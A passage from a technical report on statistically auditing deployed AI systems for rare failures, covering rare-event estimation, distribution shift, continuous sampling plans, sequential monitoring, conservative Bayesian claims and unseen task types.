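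The other two methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculated how often that distribution would produce the rare output, instead of searching for inputs that trigger it. In *quadratic logit decomposition*, the researchers split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

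Importance sampling generally did best, and both approaches beat guessing a single constant. However, importance sampling usually returns zero if the search finds no triggering input. To score such results, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this adjustment with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also adapted *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of commoner ones. If *s* measures how close a case is to failure and *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are rising thresholds, then

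$$P(s\ge L_K)=P(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

If each of six steps lets through 10% of the cases that reach it, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. The auditor can estimate each step's pass rate from perhaps 1,000 cases, keeping those that pass and generating similar ones for the next step.

Their estimator was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models when errors in both directions counted about equally, and the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

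### Larger models and artificial prompts

Splitting needs a measure that rises gradually on the way to failure, such as the length of a reply. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used reply length in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. Their method needs only prompts and replies, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations.

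Eshra and colleagues needed a prompt distribution they could calculate with, so they generated prompts by a mathematical procedure that strings together tokens from another model's vocabulary. The estimates changed substantially when they changed that other model. They say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior they studied occurs in deployment.

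*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) focuses on benchmark questions that models nearly always get right. It uses a small number of trials to learn which questions are most likely to cause errors, then applies importance sampling. For error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, it reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate. At the lower rate, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trials to match that precision. But as the example with two kinds of failure shows, a small standard error doesn't rule out a group of errors that rarely appears under the altered distribution.

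### Whether an altered model fails in the same way

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely altered models reproduce the failures of the original. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short replies to each of 20 prompts, and labelled all one billion replies for simple features such as swear words. This gave them large collections of genuine rare replies for comparison.

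No method produced replies close to the genuine ones with little computing. Writing special prompts or adding steering vectors took little computing, but the resulting replies remained very different from the genuine ones even with more. For a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged", the genuine replies with profanity included ordinary explanations that happened to contain a swear word, while the steered model produced strings of near-gibberish. Methods whose replies were closer to the genuine ones also estimated the failure probability more accurately.

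Xun and colleagues tried mixing the altered model with the original, as Angell and colleagues do, and the replies became more faithful for every method they tried it on. Xun's results are therefore a reason to check steered models carefully, but they don't show that Angell's estimates are wrong.

Training the model on genuine failures eventually worked better than prompting or steering, but someone has to find those failures first. In the "sandbagged" example, finding them took about 3.7 million model calls. The true rate was about 5.6 in 100,000, so ordinary sampling with the same number of calls would have found about 200 failures and estimated the rate to within about 7%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem with training a model to recognise when a reply is heading towards a rare failure, since a failure with probability μ turns up only about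 once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate replies with the original model instead of an altered one. They use the model's internal activations to identify unfinished replies that seem likelier to end in failure, and periodically shift computing effort towards them. This removes the risk that an altered model cannot produce some failures. But if the activations are a poor guide, most of the effort could still go to replies that are less likely to fail.

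### Checks at deployment scale

The largest checks so far took place outside deployment. Wu and Hilton tested tiny models with single-token outputs on billions of inputs. Xun and colleagues sampled a billion replies of at most 50 tokens each, but to only 20 prompts. Jones and colleagues tested commercial models, but on only up to 100,000 machine-written prompts per test, because simulating a real service's volume would have cost too much. None of these studies compared its estimates with failures in a live service. OpenAI's deployment simulation did, but it counted failures directly, so it can't measure very rare ones.

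Checking a forecast against live traffic would take a lot of human review, even for an operator with a complete log. If the forecast failure rate is one in a million, 100 million outputs should contain about 100 failures. A classifier with the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the earlier examples would also flag about 100,000 good outputs, which would take people more than 3,000 hours to review.

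## How often to sample again when usage or the model changes

After an audit, people may send different inputs to the same system. The developer may also replace the model or change the software that runs it, so the same inputs get different replies. Either kind of change can be sudden, as with a tax deadline or a new release, or so gradual that it is hard to notice from one week to the next.

The two kinds of change affect the failure rate separately. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of input *x* in the audited traffic and *Q*(*x*) its share later. Let *h*(*x*) be the chance that the audited system fails on that input, and *h*′(*x*) the chance that the later system does. The change in the failure rate is

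$$\sum_x \bigl[Q(x)-P(x)\bigr]h(x)\;+\;\sum_x Q(x)\bigl[h'(x)-h(x)\bigr]$$

The left-hand sum is the effect of changed inputs, and the right-hand sum is the effect of a changed system. An auditor who measures how the traffic has changed can bound the left-hand sum but learns nothing about the right-hand one. For example, Anthropic's misrouting bug would have harmed answers even if users had sent the same requests as before.

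### Carrying an old bound forward

If the system stays the same, the failure rate rises most when every input that has become more common always fails and every input that has become less common never does. The rise then equals the total share that the more common inputs gained. This is the *total-variation distance* between the old and new traffic, so

$$r_Q\le r_P+\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|Q(x)-P(x)\bigr|$$

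where *r*ₚ and *r*_Q are the old and new failure rates.

For rare failures, this bound is nearly useless. If the distance is 1%, a zero-failure bound of 0.1% becomes 1.1%, and real distances are often larger. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, so the distance between those two samples was at least 7%, and dividing the traffic into finer categories can only increase it. A 0.1% bound from November would have become at least 7.1% by February, although the true failure rate probably changed far less.

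A limit on the ratio between new and old shares is often more useful. If no input's share has grown by more than a factor of *M*, then

$$r_Q=\sum_x Q(x)h(x)\le M\sum_x P(x)h(x)=M\,r_P$$

If no input has more than doubled its share, the 0.1% bound becomes 0.2%, however many inputs have changed. If tax questions become eight times as common before a deadline and nothing else grows faster, the bound becomes 0.8%. The actual failure rate can rise by as large a factor as the bound. In the original payroll example, all the failures are in payroll conversions, so if their share rises tenfold at the end of the month, from 0.1% to 1%, the overall failure rate also rises tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.2%.

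The ratio is infinite for an input that never occurred before. The auditor can handle these inputs separately by assuming they all fail. If 0.5% of the traffic is new and no other input has more than doubled its share, the limit is 0.2% + 0.5%, or 0.7%.

Neither the distance nor the ratio is easy to measure from samples. In the earlier example with 20 common task types and 5,000 rare ones, two random samples of 3,000 from the same unchanged log would appear about 42% apart, because most rare types would occur in only one sample or in neither. An automated classifier can avoid this sampling problem by counting task types over the whole log. But it can't detect a change within a type, such as a move to a payroll format that the system handles badly.

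### When the tests don't match the use

Engineers who test nuclear protection systems have the same problem. These systems shut down a reactor when something goes wrong, and each kind of event that should trigger a shutdown is a class of demand. According to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017), testing is realistic when the number of tests for each class is proportional to how often that class occurs in operation. But these frequencies may be uncertain or differ between plants.

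Their solution is close to the limit for unequally sampled strata given earlier. If *n*ᵢ tests of class *i* all succeed and the class makes up a share *p*ᵢ of demands in operation, the 95% limit on the overall failure rate is approximately

$$3\times\max_i\frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

Here *p*ᵢ can be any future share, so the auditor can recalculate the limit whenever the mix changes. This calculation assumes each class's failure rate stays the same.

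Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 successful tests in five classes, of which the rarest has only six tests. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the rarest class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the limit rises to 4%, about 40 times as high, because six tests give little evidence about a class that is now much more common.

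Running 300 more tests on that class, a 10% increase in total testing, would have prevented most of this. After those tests, a 10-point shift towards any class could raise the limit by a factor of at most 2.3. Giving all five classes 300 extra tests would keep the limit at 0.1% after any such shift.

A stratified audit therefore remains useful for longer. Suppose an auditor checks 300 payroll conversions and 2,700 other outputs and finds no failures. If payroll conversions then grow from 0.1% to 5% of traffic, the upper limit on the whole service's failure rate stays at about 0.11%. If the auditor had instead found no failures in a simple random sample with only three payroll conversions, the same growth would raise the limit to about 3%.

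To keep the limit below a target *t*, the auditor should review more outputs of type *i* before that type's share of traffic exceeds *n*ᵢ*t*/3. With a target of 0.2% and three payroll reviews, the threshold is 0.2% of traffic. It rises to 2% with 30 reviews and 20% with 300. If the system itself has not changed, the auditor only needs to review more of the type that has grown.

This method works best when engineers can list the classes in advance. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of perhaps five tests per class, which adds at most 250 tests to a programme of 4,600 if there are 50 rare classes. With 5,000 rare task types, the same minimum would require 25,000 reviews. Users of a general-purpose AI service can also always invent another task.

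### How long a small fault lasts

When the system itself changes, the auditor has to check new outputs to find out whether it has become worse. How long this takes depends on the size of the fault and how the auditor samples.

Suppose a service with 10 million outputs a day normally has a failure rate of 0.5%. A bug then affects 0.8% of requests and spoils 10% of those, which adds 0.08 percentage points to the failure rate. Reviewers check 500 random outputs a day. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a test that has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the auditor knows the normal rate exactly, the number of reviews needed is about

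$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.005\times0.995}{0.0008^2}\approx48{,}000$$

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. At 500 reviews a day, the test takes 96 days. By then the bug has spoiled 768,000 outputs, and the auditor still has a one in five chance of missing it.

Sampling by server pool can make detection much faster. Suppose the log records which of ten pools handled each request, and the auditor reviews 50 outputs a day from each. If the affected requests all went to one pool that handled nothing else, about 10.5% of that pool's outputs would now be failures. An alarm set to go off at three or more failures among a pool's 50 daily reviews would have a 91% chance of catching the problem on the first day. If nothing were wrong, the chance of an alarm in any of the ten pools would be about 2% a day.

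The pools will rarely separate the affected requests this cleanly, so the table also includes a case where those requests make up a tenth of one pool's traffic and raise its failure rate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

| Design | Total reviews | Days | Outputs spoiled by then | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole log | 48,000 | 96 | 768,000 | 80% |
| Ten pools, one of them 10% affected | 10,000 | 20 | 160,000 | 81% |
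| Ten pools, one of them wholly affected | 500 | 1 | 8,000 | 91% |

If the fault is unrelated to the server pools, sampling by pool won't help. The auditor might find it by comparing model versions, customers or request lengths, but each additional comparison raises the chance of a false alarm.

Small faults can do more harm than large ones before anyone detects them. Halving the added failure rate halves the daily harm but quadruples the number of reviews needed to detect the fault. A bug that added 0.04 points instead of 0.08 would take over a year to detect in a random sample of the whole log and would spoil about 1.5 million outputs in that time.

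For a planned change, the developer can send a random half of the traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one, so that both receive the same mix of inputs and the comparison doesn't rely on an old baseline. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% would take about 3,700 reviews of each version, or 15 days at the same total review rate. The developer could also run the new version on old prompts before release, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

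Detecting gradual deterioration requires a fixed baseline. If the failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, it goes from 0.5% to about 1% in a year. An auditor who compares each week's 3,500 reviews with the previous week's will almost never detect the rise, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.17 points. Comparing the latest week with the original 0.5% would show a difference of about three standard errors by the end of the year.

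### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories faced this problem on production lines, where inspectors must keep deciding how closely to check the next items. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a founder of statistical quality control, proposed a plan now called CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it as a plan for "belt" production of separate units.

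The inspector starts by checking every unit until *i* consecutive units are good. After that, the inspector checks only a random fraction *f* of the units. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector returns to checking every unit until *i* consecutive units are good again. Whenever the inspector finds a defective unit, workers replace it with a good one.

Dodge assumed a stable process, in which every unit has the same probability *p* of being defective, independently of the others. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the resulting share of units that the inspector checks:

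$$F(p)=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

The share of units that leave the line defective is *p*[1 − *F*(*p*)]. The table applies this formula, with *i* = 100 and *f* = 1/10, to an AI agent that drafts refund decisions. Reviewers can correct the drafts before the company sends them.

| Failure rate of the drafts | Share reviewed | Failure rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
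| 2.1% | 48% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

Customers receive the most wrong decisions when the agent is moderately bad, because a very bad agent triggers so much checking that reviewers catch most of its errors. As long as the agent's failure rate is stable, at most 1.09% of the decisions customers receive will be wrong in the long run, however high that rate is.

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this stability, but a different one. With *k* = 1/*f*, the formula in Hryniewicz's survey becomes

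$$\frac{k-1}{k+i}$$

The formula follows from the worst possible sequence of units. While the inspector is checking everything, a defect can't get through and only prolongs the checking, so in the worst case the next *i* units are all good and every unit is defective once sampling begins. The inspector then takes an average of *k* units to find a defect. Each cycle therefore averages *k* + *i* units, of which *k* − 1 leave the line defective. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, derived the limit for the version in which the inspector selects each unit with probability 1/*k*.

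For the refund agent, the worst case is 9/110, or 8.2%, compared with 1.09% for a stable process. Hryniewicz recounts the objection that only an "evil demon" who knew what the inspector was doing could produce such a sequence. An ordinary fault is therefore unlikely to produce this sequence, but the limit is still useful because it requires no assumption about how failures arise.

A sudden jump in the failure rate is more realistic. Reviewers who sample one decision in ten miss an average of nine bad decisions before they find one, whatever the new failure rate. Finding one takes about 200 decisions at a failure rate of 5% and about 2,000 at 0.5%. Returning to full review after a single error also makes the workload erratic, so Dodge and a colleague later proposed a version in which reviewers return to full review only if a second error follows soon after the first.

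Dodge's plan suits AI outputs that can wait for a reviewer, such as refunds, contracts or software changes, but not replies from a chatbot that answers millions of people within seconds. An automated grader could check every reply that quickly, but it may miss defects, and the guarantees above depend on the inspector recognising every one.

### Checking every day without too many false alarms

The 48,000-review test is valid if the auditor looks at the result once, at the end, but auditors want to look every day. If they ran a separate test each day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month.

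*Sequential tests* allow continual checking. One kind keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a number after each review. To test whether the failure rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.58%, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.58/0.5, or 1.16, after each failure, and by 0.9942/0.995, or about 0.9992, after each clean output. If the failure rate is still 0.5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

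$$0.005\times1.16+0.995\times\frac{0.9942}{0.995}=1$$

A score that starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). An auditor who raises an alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking the score every day for years.

If the failure rate is 0.58% from the start, the score takes an average of about 49,000 reviews to reach 20, or 98 days at 500 a day. The fixed test takes about as long but misses the rise one time in five, while the sequential test will eventually detect it. If the fault is worse than expected and the failure rate rises to 1%, the sequential test's average drops to about 4,400 reviews, or nine days.

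A fault that begins later can take far longer to detect, because the score tends to shrink while nothing is wrong. After 200 days without a fault, the score would typically be about 0.003, and a fault that began then would take an average of about 288 days to raise it to 20. The auditor can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method known as CUSUM. The average delay then falls to about 70 days or less, however long the monitor has been running. But the auditor no longer has a 95% chance of never seeing a false alarm, and in this example would see one about every 600 days.

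*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, applies sequential testing to models in use. It tests for a rise in the model's error rate (or another measure of harm) rather than for any change in the inputs. This avoids false alarms when users take up a new task that the model does well, but someone has to determine whether each sampled output was right. A reviewer may check a summary in two minutes, but a tax answer may look right until the tax office rejects it a year later, and no statistical method can detect the error until someone can recognise it.

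*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines this kind of monitoring with prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting an automated grader. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5% and the grader again catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. The best weighting of its scores would reduce the variance by about 74%, which would cut the 48,000 reviews to about 13,000, or 25 days of reviews. With the same grader and a failure rate of 0.02%, the reduction was 14%.

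Another extension, *Monitoring risks in test-time adaptation* (2025), deals with models that keep adapting to new data while people use them, which means these models change from one review to the next.

### Retraining instead of re-auditing

When a monitor detects a rise in failures, people have to fix the cause. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a system that would correct itself through continued training. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company.

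Two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, a model that simulates a human judge decides, and training rewards the systems based on that decision. If the debate rewards honest answers, an agent trained this way should learn to give them nearly all the time. The safety case then has to show that the agent's error rate will stay below some limit ε when the questions change.

One proposal is to keep training the agent while people use it. The system evaluates every answer and action by debate, and updates the agent after every *k* steps. If a new type of question causes errors, the debates should expose them and the next update should make them less common. An audit of a random sample could provide a similar signal with less work, but the signal would be noisier and rare errors would take longer to find.

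The argument needs a use in which no small number of errors can do much damage. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and *T* the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that, with a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

When the number of decisions, *T*, grows a hundredfold, the limit on total loss grows only tenfold, so the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Waiting ten times as long between updates makes the limit on total loss ten times higher. Total loss can still grow, and errors may come in bursts when the questions change.

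If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be very large and the limit would be useless, because the damage might occur before the next update. In the sketch, the agent therefore works only in an offline data centre, which staff reset after each job of perhaps 12 hours. Each finished research paper must also pass several more debates before anyone uses it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about continued training does not hold in high-stakes uses.

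Even in a low-stakes use, training corrects only the errors the judge recognises. The judge's random mistakes should cancel out, but if the judge consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, every update reinforces that error. An audit using the same judge would miss the error. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to show the agent has explored the best strategies during training.

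Continued training also changes *h*(*x*) with each update, so the bounds on changed inputs no longer apply. The developer then needs either a fresh sample or evidence that the updates since the earlier audit do no harm.

### Fixed dates or events

Laws and commitments often set a fixed interval between audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed date is easy to enforce, and a company cannot avoid the audit by deciding that nothing important has changed. But a fault that begins at a random time will last six months on average before the next annual audit. The bug in the detection example would spoil about 1.5 million outputs in that time. Even then, a random sample of 3,000 outputs would be unlikely to reveal the bug, because the sample would contain an average of 17.4 failures, compared with 15 without the bug.

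For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, which it calls post-market monitoring, and to have the system assessed again after a substantial modification. Similarly, the safety-case example described earlier requires a new case once a model's capabilities have improved by more than a stated amount.

Sampling again after specific events is a good way to catch sudden changes that someone knows about, such as a new model, a rewritten system prompt or a large new customer. It is less reliable when the cause looks unimportant. A routine load-balancing change made Anthropic's misrouting much worse, and a rule that required a new audit only after a model release would not have triggered one. OpenAI found that, for the median category of failure, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between models.

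An operator can divide its reviews between a continuous random sample and separate audits. If it can review 500 outputs a day and uses 300 of those reviews for the continuous sample, that leaves 73,000 a year, enough for 24 audits of 3,000 outputs each. It could run these audits after releases, before known peaks such as tax deadlines, or when a task type has grown so much that it needs more reviews than it received last time. With fewer reviews a day, the continuous sample would take longer to detect a general rise in failures, and would need 160 days instead of 96 to detect the bug in the example.

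An annual audit is more useful if it examines this whole process. Auditors could compare the log with billing records to find missing outputs, check whether the company drew new samples when its own rules required them, and have a second group of reviewers grade some of the same outputs. Evaluators who work inside a company could do this throughout the year. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. How much they can learn about changes in use will depend on their access to logs and records of software changes.

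There is still no accepted method for choosing the sampling interval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with over 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent". Its open questions include how often to monitor and whether dates or events should decide, both raised by workshop participants, and what should trigger a new evaluation, raised in one of the papers. The report doesn't recommend answers.

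Several of the obstacles it lists would directly undermine the methods in this section. Participants said that they lacked reliable correct answers for checking outputs, and a sequential test can't count errors without them. They had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many servers, which makes it harder to sample by server pool. Some also struggled to keep up with suppliers that frequently add features to AI products. Such customers may miss a change that should prompt them to sample again.

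## Claims that no sampling design can support

No sample of outputs, however large, can support claims about an AI system that concern uses missing from the log or losses with no known upper limit. Some other claims would take more reviews than anyone could carry out.

### The price of very low failure rates

Under the zero-failure bound, an audit needs about 30 million reviews with no failures to show that fewer than one output in 10 million fails. At two minutes each, those reviews would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. Even after that, a service with 10 million outputs a day could have almost one failure a day.

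Aircraft engineers work to stricter targets, commonly fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

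Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system for very rare failures. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years on average.

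They also considered whether fixing bugs during testing would help. *Reliability growth models* predict a program's failure rate from how it fell after earlier repairs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the last one. Common bugs turn up early, so each later repair takes longer and improves the program less.

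Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and the assessor has no other evidence. Under one standard way of representing ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The formula equals one half when *t* equals *t*₀. By this formula, if an auditor has seen 3,000 clean outputs, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean and a 0.03% chance that all of the next day's 10 million will be.

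Neither paper implies that the same numerical limit applies to every system. Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average total test time falls to 16 days. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. They add that doubts about the *test oracle*, the program that decides whether each result is correct, then become more important.

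AI outputs are hard to check at scale because the only checker fast enough for 30 million essays or tax answers is usually another model, which may not recognise some kinds of failure.

### Adding evidence from outside the sample

An auditor may have evidence beyond the sample, such as the developer's good record with similar systems or engineers' separate tests of the parts. Such evidence can reduce the number of reviews needed, but turning it into a full prior distribution requires many judgments that nobody can justify.

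*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the assessor updates every prior consistent with that statement in the usual way and uses the worst result.

Even 10% doubt about a safety claim can greatly increase the expected risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a one in 100 chance. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000 per flight, 10,000 times the certified figure.

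Clean operation then reduces the risk that a cautious assessor has to assume. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, provide the formal basis. Let *y* be the claimed failure rate and *x* the doubt about the claim. After *n* clean, independent outputs, the worst prior puts the doubtful case at a failure rate of about 1/*n*. A much higher rate would probably have produced a failure by now, and a much lower one would do little harm. When *x* is small, the limit on the chance that the next output fails is approximately

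$$y+\frac{x}{e\,(1-x)\,n}$$

If an assessor is already 90% confident in a claimed rate *y* of one in 10 million, 3,000 clean outputs give a limit of about 1 in 73,000, compared with about 1 in 3,000 from the formula for an assessor with no other evidence. Lowering the limit to two in 10 million would take about 400,000 clean outputs instead of 5 million. However, no number of clean outputs can bring the limit below *y*.

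The 90% needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its *k* previous uses. An assessor who initially knew nothing about the method's chance of success should expect the next use to succeed with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), so eight successes give 90%. But "success" would mean that each of eight earlier models failed at most once in 10 million outputs, which their developer is unlikely to have established. The new model would also have to resemble the old ones in whatever ways affect its failures.

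Strigini recommends stating a backup claim as well. If an assessor knows that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the initial limit falls from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 100,000. After about 10,000 clean outputs, the backup claim stops helping because the worst case consistent with the sample is already below 1 in 10,000.

All of this assumes that the outputs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor isn't sure of this, more clean results can reduce confidence in the system. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is an acceptable one in 10,000 and failures are independent, and a 10% chance that the rate is an unacceptable 1% and all the tests pass or fail together, perhaps because they share a hidden setting. The acceptable system would have a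 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, while the unacceptable one would have a 99% chance. After seeing 30,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system is acceptable should therefore fall from 90% to 31%.

A random sample of individual outputs from a log can support claims about that log, but not about next month's outputs, because a hidden setting may have changed for all users by then.

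### Uses with no chance of selection

Suppose an AI assistant gains a payment tool on Monday, and payments will soon make up 5% of its actions. Last week's log contains no payments. Two versions of the assistant could behave identically on every task in that log, even though one will get every payment right and the other will get every payment wrong.

An audit of the log gives the same results for both versions, so any estimation method gives both the same failure rate. Their true rates will differ by 5 percentage points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 2.5 points for one of them. Reviewing or reweighting the entire log would not reduce this minimum error.

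The auditor could assume that payments will fail as often as the assistant's other tool calls, but that assumption would need its own evidence. Developers can get some evidence by having the assistant make test payments with imaginary money and sampling them at random, but they would still have to argue that real payments will be similar.

Williams and colleagues say that with their deployment simulation, coverage largely depends on running enough simulated conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the failures in them. This is reasonable for uses that appear in old conversations, but replaying a million conversations from before the payment tool existed reveals little about how the assistant will make payments. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks, and such tests can include tasks that no user has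 yet requested.

A developer can also restrict what the assistant may do. It could leave the payment tool off, or allow payments only to suppliers a customer has already approved. The safety case then covers a use the auditor can sample, and the software has to block everything else. The auditor has to count any other traffic that gets through as a failure. Restrictions suit a refund agent better than a general-purpose assistant, whose customers pay for its ability to do things nobody listed beforehand.

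### How far ahead an auditor can predict new tasks

Even without new tools, users sometimes ask for things they haven't asked for before. The Good–Turing estimate gives the share of traffic that belongs to task types missing from a sample, but an auditor may also want to know how many new types will appear next month.

The naturalist Alexander Corbet asked a similar question in the 1940s, after trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, from R. A. Fisher and later Good and Toulmin, comes from alternately adding and subtracting these counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives 75. If the new sample is *t* times the size of the old one, and Φᵢ is the number of types seen exactly *i* times, the estimate is

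$$\hat U=\Phi_1t-\Phi_2t^2+\Phi_3t^3-\cdots$$

In the earlier example with 20 common task types and 5,000 rare ones, a sample of 3,000 outputs contains, on average, 1,111 rare types that appear once, 167 that appear twice and 17 that appear three times. The formula predicts about 960 new types in a second sample of 3,000, which is correct on average. It fails for a second sample twice as large as the first, because a common type that appeared 75 times in the first sample would add 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², to the estimate.

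Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reduced the effect of these terms by giving less weight to types that had appeared many times. Their estimators can predict the number of new types in samples up to about log *n* times as large as the original sample of *n*. They also proved that no method that has to work for every possible mix of types can do this for much larger samples.

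The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so a sample of 3,000 outputs supports predictions for roughly the next 24,000, up to a constant factor. At 10 million outputs a day, that is under four minutes of traffic. If an automated classifier labelled the task type of every output in a day's log, the predictions could cover roughly the next 16 days. Both estimates assume that the mix of tasks stays the same and that outputs arrive independently.

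Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare types. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, follows earlier researchers in assuming that their frequencies have a power-law tail. If *S* is the number of types seen so far, the prediction is then

$$\hat U=S\left[(1+t)^{\Phi_1/S}-1\right]$$

In the example, *S* is about 1,316, and the formula predicts about 8,600 new types in a further sample ten times as large. Such a sample would contain 3,500 new types on average, and only about 3,700 unseen types exist. The prediction is far too high because the rare types are all equally common, which violates the assumption.

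New task types may also arrive together. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition discovers either every species or none. Similarly, a large company might sign up for an AI service and bring 500 internal task types on the same day, which none of these methods could have predicted from earlier users.

### Losses with no upper limit

A safety case may need a limit on average harm as well as on how often harm occurs. The limit on average harm is much harder to establish from a sample when a single failure could do unlimited harm. The table compares two imaginary systems.

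| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cause a loss | none | 1 in a million |
| Size of each loss | – | $1 billion |
| Average loss per output | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from 10 million outputs | $0 | $10 billion |
| Chance that 3,000 random outputs contain no loss | 100% | 99.7% |

An audit of 3,000 outputs will almost certainly give the same results for both systems. The zero-failure bound is correct for both, since fewer than 0.1% of outputs cause a loss. But suppose the auditor also has a formula that turns a clean sample into an upper limit of $2,000 on the average loss. If each of System B's losses were $5 billion instead of $1 billion, its average loss would be $5,000. The sample would still be clean 99.7% of the time, and each time the auditor would report a false limit. Any other finite limit would also be false if the losses were large enough.

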